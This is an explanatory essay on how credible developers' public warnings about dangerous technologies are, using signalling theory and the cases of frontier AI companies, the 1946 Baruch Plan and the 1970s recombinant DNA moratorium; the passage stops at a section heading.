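# Risk warnings by the developers of dangerous technologies

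## What a developer's warning can tell its audience

In a developer warning, an organisation publicly claims that a technology it builds or seeks to control could do grave harm. The United States gave such a warning in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Molecular biologists gave one in the 1970s about their own experiments with DNA. In recent years, most warnings have come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their day.

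Many organisations that warn about a technology keep building it. In January 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a document on how its model, Claude, should behave. Business Today (2026) reported that the document said AI may be one of the most world-changing and "potentially dangerous" technologies in history, and acknowledged that Anthropic was developing it anyway. The company argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful rivals.

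That reason may be right, and Anthropic may believe it. A firm can consistently keep racing while asking for a law that would slow everyone. But a company that had no fears and only wanted to look powerful and responsible could have published the same sentences. The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both sincere alarm and advertising, since companies that seek enormous sums from investors need to be selling an enormously powerful technology. The newsletter Big Technology, in *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, argues instead that warnings would be a massive failure as marketing, because they invite hearings and pauses and could spoil the companies' share offerings.

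To learn about a danger from a developer's warning, a listener needs to know how likely the developer would have been to give the same warning if there were no danger.

### Audiences and kinds of statement

A public warning reaches several audiences, each with a different decision to make. Officials decide whether to regulate. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had them in mind in a 2026 essay that asked for binding rules on AI and compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. Rivals decide whether to slow down too or take the developer's customers. Staff decide whether to stay, and members of the public decide whether to use the product and whom to vote for. Investors decide what the company is worth. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网 (2026), in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？*) reported a discussion in which Kirsten Korosec, an editor at TechCrunch, suggested that investors may read danger as a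 sign of technical lead and value the company more highly.

Even listeners with the same job can differ in how credible they find a signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, about signals of resolve between states. The signals generally worked, but how credible members found them varied with their foreign-policy outlook, not with their military or political experience.

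This section uses five terms for what these audiences hear. *Cheap talk* is a statement the speaker can make at no loss, whether it is true or false, as when someone selling a house tells a buyer that the neighbours are quiet. A *costly signal* is an act that gives information about the speaker because a different kind of speaker would not benefit from copying it. For example, a dealer whose used cars are sound can afford to give a two-year warranty, while a dealer whose cars break down would lose money on the repairs. A *commitment* is a promise about future conduct that the speaker would lose something by breaking, as when a smoker gives a friend £500 to keep if the smoker ever lights another cigarette. A *conditional promise* is an offer to show restraint if others do something specific. One neighbour might offer to stop playing music at ten if the other keeps the dog in at night. A *bargaining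 threat* is a statement that harm or loss will follow unless the listener concedes something, as when a builder who is halfway through fitting a kitchen says he will walk off the job unless the owner pays more.

One speech can contain a warning, a proposal and a threat, and speaker and listener may disagree about which it contains. After Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that demanding one's preferred regulation this way would look like blackmailing the public and the political system. The Croatian outlet 24sata reported the remark in *Zašto nam tech divovi govore da će nas AI sve pobiti?*, its account of a Guardian analysis. Amodei had published a warning with a proposal attached, and Sacks described it as something close to a bargaining threat. Other critics suspect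 developers of raising rivals' costs (backing a rule that hurts oneself because it hurts competitors more) or of forestalling regulation (adopting voluntary rules to keep lawmakers from imposing stricter ones).

### How far a warning should move a listener

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an audience thinks a new technology has a 20% chance of being gravely dangerous. The developer knows more than the audience but makes mistakes. A candid developer warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not.

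Take 1,000 technologies of this sort, each with a candid developer. Of the 200 dangerous ones, 180 come with a warning. So do 80 of the 800 safe ones. That makes 260 warnings, of which 180 are right, and an audience that hears one should raise its belief in danger from 20% to 69%. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief on new evidence:

P(danger | warning) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

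Now suppose a developer issues a warning whatever it finds, perhaps because a dangerous product sounds powerful. It warns about all 1,000 technologies, 200 of which are dangerous, so the audience's estimate of the chance that any one of them is dangerous stays at 20%. The 200 true warnings are useless to the audience only because the developer would have issued them anyway.

Usually the audience does not know which developer it faces. If it thinks the two equally likely, a warning has a 95% chance of appearing when there is danger (the average of 90% and 100%) and a 55% chance when there is none (the average of 10% and 100%). A warning then raises belief in danger to 0.19 / 0.63, or 30%. It also lowers the chance that the developer is candid from 50% to about 21%, because most warnings come from the developer that always warns. Silence would be far more informative and would lower belief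 in danger to below 3%, because only a candid developer ever keeps quiet in this example.

Much of the disagreement over whether AI companies' warnings are marketing is about how many companies would warn whether or not they believed in the danger. Many would if Serazio is right about the commercial reward, but few would if Big Technology is right that warnings hurt the companies. The difference matters a lot because, with the numbers above, an audience would have to start out 86% sure that the developer was candid for a warning to raise its belief in the danger to even 50%.

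### When cheap talk informs

A statement can be informative even if the speaker gives up nothing to make it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, whose employer has a demanding post and an undemanding one to fill. If Sally would be stressed in a post too hard for her and bored in one too easy, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can ask her. If she wants the demanding post whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim high ability even if she lacks it, and the employer learns nothing. Talking is equally easy for her in both cases, but only in the first does the belief she wants the employer to hold depend on her actual ability.

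A developer is like the Sally who wants the right post to the extent that it would itself suffer from a catastrophe that officials failed to prevent. It is like the Sally who wants the money to the extent that it gains whenever people think its product is fearsome, or whenever they think it is safe. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If the speaker and listener want the same thing, complete honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by behaving differently. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, talk conveys no useful information.

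Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens in between. Their speaker knows the truth and would like the listener to act as if it were somewhat different. They showed that in equilibrium the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that, under some further assumptions, the listener does better the closer the two sides' preferences are. Talk, in other words, informs less as interests diverge. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one; the theorem was right.)

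For example, suppose the danger of a technology lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer always wants the audience's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. Exact reports cannot work, because the audience would subtract 0.1, the developer would add another 0.1, and so on. But the developer can use two vague messages, "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The audience then takes the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65, as its estimate. If the developer knows the danger is 0.25, it wants an estimate of 0.35. Saying "low" gives an estimate 0.20 below that and saying "high" gives one 0.30 above it, so the developer truthfully says "low". If the developer's bias were 0.05 instead of 0.1, three ranges would be possible, but with a bias of 0.25 or more, no message would be informative.

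By this reasoning, officials might sensibly trust a developer to distinguish serious dangers from minor ones but pay little attention to whether it puts a risk at 10% or 25%. The model assumes that both sides know the size and direction of the developer's bias, which they do not in the case of AI. Serazio's view is that a company gains by overstating danger, while according to Big Technology it would gain by playing danger down.

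Farrell and Rabin also point out that it is always consistent for an audience to ignore cheap talk and for the speaker, knowing this, to babble. But they think people actually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They add that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, which is some reason not to treat every self-interested speaker as a liar.

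A second audience can also affect whether a speaker is honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) discusses a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands from its union. The firm would always claim to be profitable if it spoke only to the rating agency, and always claim to be poor if it spoke only to the union. In public, it must tell both the same thing, so the opposite temptations may cancel out and leave it honest. But heads of state who might be frank with each other in private may only posture if the public is listening.

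On the traditional view of investors, a developer that exaggerated danger to impress officials would see its share price fall, which would help to keep it honest. If Korosec is right that investors see danger as a sign of a technical lead, officials and investors both reward the same exaggeration, and the share price no longer discourages it.

### When a delay informs

Developers can also act on their warnings, most simply by delaying a product. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer loses 6 in sales by delaying. It loses 10 by shipping a product it believes is dangerous, through expected lawsuits, lost customers and bad conscience, and nothing by shipping one it believes is safe. The public rewards a delay with a better reputation, worth either 4 or 8 to the developer.

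| | Ship | Delay, if reputation is worth 4 | Delay, if reputation is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried developer | −10 | −2 | +2 |
| Unworried developer | 0 | −2 | +2 |

In this example, a delay costs a developer 6. If the reward for delaying is 4, the worried developer delays, because it would rather lose 2 than the 10 it expects to lose by shipping. The unworried developer ships, so observers can tell the two apart. If the reward is 8, both developers delay because it is profitable, and observers can't tell which one is worried. A delay distinguishes them only when the reward is less than 6.

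If every developer delays, an alert public would presumably stop giving a reward of 8 for it. The high reward is more likely to last if it does not depend on people believing that the developer is worried, for instance if news of a product too dangerous to release attracts investors.

A delay can also be so expensive that even a worried developer would ship, in which case a release doesn't tell the audience whether the developer is worried. If a delay cost 15 and earned 4, the worried developer would lose 11 by waiting and only 10 by shipping. Frontier AI may be near this point. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that competition sets in and margins shrink after a model's first few months on the market, so every week of delay reduces the short time a developer has to make its finances work. If he is right, a prompt release is only weak evidence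 that a developer isn't worried, while a long delay is strong evidence that it is worried or has some other trouble.

The same reasoning applies to individuals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. According to 凤凰网, Anthony Ha of TechCrunch distinguished Coxon from executives who talk about risk but stay, because leaving required a professional sacrifice. Big Technology observes that critics of AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it adds that this does not invalidate what they say. An outsider needs to know both what a person gave up by leaving and what they stood to gain.

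### Four kinds of costly signal

Delay is one of several burdens a developer can take on to make a warning credible. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options for AI into four kinds. The scheme comes from work on threats between states. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) derived it from whether the sender bears the burden now or later and whether the sender's later conduct changes that burden.

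| Kind | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only by backing down | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration requirements; large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the chips in data centres |
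| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. Quek gives the example of a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. The packing took effort, which is wasted only if the person stays.

CSET defines a costly signal as one where the sender loses something by backing down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because a sunk cost is gone whether or not the sender backs down. A sunk cost is informative only when an insincere sender would not have thought it worth incurring.

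Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then judged how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more credible only at 10, whereas reducible costs did so even at 2. The scenarios were brief and the countries imaginary, so the finding applies only loosely to companies, but it suggests that small sacrifices persuade few people unless the sender can recover them by keeping its word.

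A harder objection concerns speakers with much to gain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and instalment costs offer little assurance, because a state with aggressive plans has even more reason than a peaceful one to calm its adversaries while it is still vulnerable, so it will accept the same costs and wait. Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain from breaking it, and that gain could be immense. Intentions can also change, because new people take over or because power alters what the old ones want. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, such as assets in escrow that the state recovers only by keeping its promise, but doubt that anyone could make the deposit large enough.

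Companies present a milder version of much the same problem. A firm that expects to dominate a vast market can afford to spend heavily on looking careful, and its future directors may not keep a promise that its present ones made sincerely. This matters most for public pledges, which are the most common signals in the table and the easiest to make. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that declarations of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because to do so they would have to coincide reliably with ethical conduct. A pledge to test models constrains a developer only if somebody would notice a breach and penalize it.

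Outsiders also have to guess how much a developer has given up. The CSET brief treats Anthropic's early decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product as an "instalment cost". How much that decision showed depends on what Anthropic lost by waiting and what it gained in reputation, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may calculate such costs differently from governments.

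### Sincere and mistaken

A credible signal shows what the speaker believes, but that belief may be false. Suppose the audience that had put the probability of danger at 30% now sees the developer delay its product, a sacrifice only a worried developer would make. The audience can conclude that the warning was sincere, but should raise its estimate only to 69%, because even candid developers warned about 80 safe technologies for every 180 dangerous ones.

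The 69% figure assumes that the developer is good at telling dangerous technologies from safe ones. An honest developer might still warn about 60% of dangerous technologies and 40% of safe ones, in which case its warning raises the audience's estimate of the probability of danger only from 20% to 27%.

Nobody knows the corresponding rates for AI companies. In September 2026, a manager of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. In the discussion that 凤凰网 reported, Ha called this a subjective probability with no checkable calculation behind it. Big Technology calls such figures guesswork but accepts that many people who offer them are sincere.

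Agreement among developers helps only if they reached their views separately. Warnings from two candid developers would raise the audience's belief in the danger to 95% if their evidence were independent, but would leave it at 69% if they had relied on the same test results and made the same mistakes in reading them. Candid developers can also miss a danger by honest mistake. In the example, they released 20 of the 200 dangerous technologies without warning.

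## The Baruch Plan of 1946: the only nuclear power offers to give up the bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Ten months later, while it was still the only country with the bomb, it offered to give up its bombs if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the offer to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, told the delegates that they must choose between world peace and world destruction.

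### The scientists who warned first

A year earlier, a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had secretly warned the government that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), named after the committee's chair, the physicist James Franck, argued that scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics and that a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had uranium of its own. Other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight or ten. The report also argued that a bigger stock of bombs would not make America safe, because an enemy that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could think of was to scatter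 the country's cities and main industries.

The committee asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. It suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, then offering to renounce it. The scientists thought that a surprise attack would shock even friendly countries, and that a government that had secretly built the bomb and suddenly used it would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. They expected other countries to believe a government that had held back, presumably because doing so in the middle of a war would have been a sacrifice.

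They gave different advice to officials who thought an agreement unlikely, writing that even a demonstration might be a mistake because it would start the arms race sooner and shorten the American lead. This argument did not depend on caring about disarmament.

Later that June the committee advising President Truman on the bomb confirmed its view that there was no alternative to using it. Army censors inked out parts of the Franck Report, and the public could not read it until 1946. But after Hiroshima the scientists could campaign openly. About thirty of them went to Washington between October and December 1945 and gained influence out of proportion to their numbers, according to the historian Jessica Wang, quoted in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The scientists wanted international control of atomic energy. Most of the rank and file also opposed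 the May-Johnson Bill, which would have given the military a large role in atomic policy, although senior figures such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, supported it. Congress set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead in August 1946.

The campaigners stood to gain from their proposals. They could expect civilian control to free them from the army's secrecy rules, and an international agency would have needed scientists to run it. They also took risks. In 1948 a committee of the House of Representatives called the physicist Edward Condon one of the weakest links in atomic security, and the Justice Department considered prosecuting Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, for publishing an open letter to Stalin. At the Oak Ridge uranium plant, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, rumours of an investigation made scientists less willing to support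 international control. The risk of prosecution outweighed the benefit of escaping army rules, though few of them could have known in 1945 how far the suspicion would go.

Their forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had usually said the Soviets would need twenty years, and many officials and members of the public believed him because he had access to the most secret information. His secrecy rules had also kept scientists who disagreed from making their case inside the government.

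### What Baruch changed

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a policy on international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, did the detailed work. Oppenheimer wrote much of the report they finished in March.

The board thought that neither a promise not to use atomic weapons nor a system of inspectors would be enough. It proposed that a new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still do research and generate power. Inspection would be easier because anyone other than the Authority found running a dangerous plant would already have broken the rules. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries,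 so a government that seized those on its own soil would alarm the others without gaining a decisive lead.

The plan relied heavily on the hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured", or made useless for bombs. Oppenheimer suggested doing this by adding another isotope (a variant of the same element) to the fuel. The board admitted that a country with enough skill might reverse the process, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing is not actually possible.

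The board said that control of raw materials had to come first but left the rest of the timetable open. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says in its section on the transition that the order of the other steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked, so it left the order to the negotiators. It did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. It also pointed out that American plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, which would leave the country "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down. Congress may have found this reassuring, though the Soviet government can hardly have done so.

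Truman chose Baruch to present the American proposal largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it to return much of the mining and refining of uranium from the Authority to private industry. He also insisted on swift punishment for violators, which none of the five great powers could veto in the Security Council. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for a long debate. America would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after an adequate system of control was working and the penalties were in place.

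Critics including Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, thought the veto was a distraction, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council's rules said. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch made so much of the veto in public that he could not easily give way on it later. He was addressing the American public as well as the Soviet Union. In polls of September 1945, about 70% of Americans had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90% doubted that their country could keep it for long.

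### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported at the time that, under the draft, countries would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to advise on preventing harmful uses. He said the veto should stay "in any circumstances".

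| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority takes control of raw materials | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium | Countries ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | America gives up its weapons in stages, on no fixed date | America disposes of them once controls work | America destroys them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
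| Violations | A seizure warns other countries, which can then respond | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Each country punishes its own violators; the veto stays |

American forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July, the first of them less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the tests as a product of rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted a larger part in atomic policy. Whether or not the tests were meant as a message to Moscow, they showed the Soviet delegates that the United States would go on developing the weapon while it negotiated. Later in the month, according to the press report *Soviet's Proposal*, Gromyko asked why countries should stockpile atomic weapons if everyone agreed that atomic energy should serve only the good of mankind. A few days after that, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy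 Control* (1946), he objected that no country had the right to tell the others to accept its plan or get no treaty.

On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote could not bring the plan into force, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. According to *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, the plan had no chance of adoption by early 1947. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks, and by 1959 they together had more than 10,000 warheads.

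### Why neither side would go first

Even if the American and Soviet governments had both sincerely preferred international control to an arms race, they would have had to carry it out in some order, and each step would have required a concession.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and thorium early, while the United States still had all its bombs and the plants to make more. Washington could then have stopped the process by deciding that the controls were not yet adequate, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had revealed, and secrecy was a large part of its protection. Several American generals favoured using force to keep it from getting the bomb. A war plan of January 1946 named 17 Soviet cities as targets, but American planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew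 so little about the country, and an honest survey of Soviet mines and plants would have helped them.

Gromyko's sequence would have put the Americans at risk instead. They would have destroyed their bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union promised not to build any and punished its own violators. If Soviet scientists had kept working on a bomb in secret, the United States might not have found out until late. It had also sent most of its soldiers home and was counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. American engineers would still have known how to build new bombs, but Western Europe might have been without that protection in the meantime.

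In a July 1946 letter to Truman, Wallace explained why the Soviets found the plan hard to accept. He wrote that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States, he argued, was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

An example with invented numbers shows how much trust the first move would take. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 5 to each side, an arms race is worth 0, and a country that makes its whole concession loses 20 if the other side then quits. The country that goes first needs to be more than 80% sure that the other will follow, because an 80% chance of gaining 5 only balances a 20% chance of losing 20. If both sides can instead split their concessions into ten equal parts and swap them one at a time, a country whose partner quits is only one part behind and loses about 2.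 It would then need to be only about 29% sure of its partner to begin.

American planners did try to proceed in stages. Vannevar Bush, who had led the government's wartime science effort, proposed in November 1945 to start with an exchange of basic science, move on to inspections and finish by converting the American bombs to peaceful uses. When Byrnes took a proposal to Moscow the next month, he left out key passages on the stages. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

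But the Soviet concession was harder to make in stages. The United States could have given up its bombs one by one, whereas a single look at a map of secret Soviet plants would have revealed most of what the Soviet Union was hiding. The Americans also had a secret that one disclosure would have given away. They had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and an honest count would have shown Stalin how weak their arsenal was.

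Inspection raised the same problem. Inspectors thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would also have shown them where to strike the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their existence.

They wrote their study partly for people thinking about how to govern AI, and the 2026 proposals for coordination between the United States and China again raise the question of who moves first. They also list ways in which the comparison fails. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build most AI. Countries can detect each other's nuclear tests fairly easily and control the supply of nuclear materials without disrupting much other industry. Once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more bombs add little to its security, but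 there is no sign yet of a similar levelling-off for AI. If they are right about verification and levelling-off, moving first could be riskier with AI than with the bomb.

### Offer, threat or monopoly

Baruch said in his speech that the United States stood ready to "proscribe and destroy this instrument" if the world joined in a pact. But the promise also depended on an adequate system of control and on American constitutional processes, so the United States would have had a large say in judging whether its conditions had been met.

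The same speech could sound like a threat, because the United States was already winning the arms race that Baruch warned would follow if the talks failed. He did not say that the United States would attack a country that rejected his terms, and he described destruction as a danger to everyone, including the victors in a war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot, who was not speaking for the government, proposed turning the plan into an open ultimatum, under which Moscow would accept it or have its atomic facilities bombed. His proposal shows how little the plan would have had to change to become a bargaining threat.

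Soviet officials mostly described the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, asked why the Americans should be able to keep making bombs through most of the process. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice be American. In October 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made the same charge about the monopoly to the General Assembly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

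This complaint had considerable merit. During the transition, the rules would have held back a country trying to build its first bomb more than the United States, which already had some. A company that backs a strict licensing law after getting its own licence gains a similar advantage over newcomers. But the last stage of the plan would have ended the American monopoly permanently. Lilienthal's consultants expected other countries to change the situation profoundly within five to twenty years anyway. A government that believed them had a selfish reason to make the offer sincerely, since it would be trading away an advantage it was going to lose.

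### How sincere the offer was

People on the American side wanted different things. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Lilienthal's consultants genuinely believed in their plan. They think Truman was at least interested enough in early 1946 to let it go forward. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* was published as the United States prepared for later arms talks with Moscow, and its foreword calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control.

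The evidence about Baruch is less favourable. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, calls the plan an "obvious propaganda ploy". Other historians think Baruch had little or no commitment to international control. He and his advisers regarded the plan as the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the country to stay ahead for decades. When Gromyko replied, they leaked stories to the press saying the delegation could not accept his proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the administration had given up any hope it once had and was negotiating for propaganda, so that the public would blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.

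Both accounts can be partly true, because the people who designed the offer were not the people who negotiated over it. The terms are weak evidence of sincerity, because a government that only wanted to look peaceful could have proposed the same plan. It would have given up little in the early steps and could expect Moscow to refuse. A pause in making bombs during the talks would have been better evidence, although even a sincere government with so few bombs might have thought a pause too dangerous.

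Soviet records suggest that a better American offer would probably have failed too. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, draws on cables from Stalin's personal archive. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification. Molotov then proposed adding international control, with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the change on 9 November.

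Holloway doubts that this was movement towards a deal. He thinks the cables show how closely the two men followed the talks, but not that they believed an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted his own bomb and wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from theirs, so it made sense for him to criticise Baruch's plan and offer a reasonable-sounding alternative. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe that Moscow did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's treaty either.

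Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. This is one diplomat's recollection, but it is consistent with the Soviet crash programme and Stalin's hostility to foreign inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the talks, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. The United States never offered to disarm first, so nobody can test how Stalin would have responded to such an offer.

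## Recombinant DNA: biologists halt their own experiments

In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments, which they thought might be dangerous, and asked scientists everywhere to do the same. By contrast, in 1946 the United States had asked other countries to accept controls before it gave up any atomic bombs.

The biologists had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. A bacterium that takes in the joined DNA copies it whenever it divides, so researchers can make as many copies of a chosen gene as they need. The carrier is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The biologists worried that a bacterium with a harmful gene might escape from a laboratory and spread.

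### One laboratory stops, 1971

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz was going to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might carry cancer genes into people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but that autumn he postponed the experiment. Mertz, who had her own doubts about genetic engineering, dropped the project.

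Berg and Mertz both lost out by halting their experiments. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found a quick way of joining DNA, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) suggests that it might have made her the first person to clone a gene. Instead, Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), took up the technique and cloned bacterial genes in March 1973. Later that year they cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Berg heard about the frog experiment only afterwards and was upset that his group had lost its lead.

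### The letter of July 1974

Boyer described the first results at a conference in June 1973. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. Researchers elsewhere were already requesting plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked to learn that some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

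Berg and ten others, including Baltimore, Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published their appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. Type 2 would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to draw up guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their appeal might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

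The general halt lasted seven months, until the meeting in February 1975. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, promised to stop type 1 experiments he had already begun. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson wrote to *Nature* to complain of pomposity. The version of the call for a halt printed there was missing a word, which made it seem to ban research he had been doing for years.

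### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. They had little evidence about the risks, because the experiments they most feared were the ones that would have shown whether their fears were justified. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH a few months after the meeting, gives the fullest account in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

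Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how a court might hold the scientists liable for an accident, and suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the final statement.

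The statement matched precautions to the estimated risk. The most worrying experiments remained off limits. For others, researchers would need secure laboratories and "biological containment", meaning bacterial strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting closed.

The National Institutes of Health issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, the most secure. Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply them to the research they supported, but private companies did not have to follow them.

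### Cambridge and Congress

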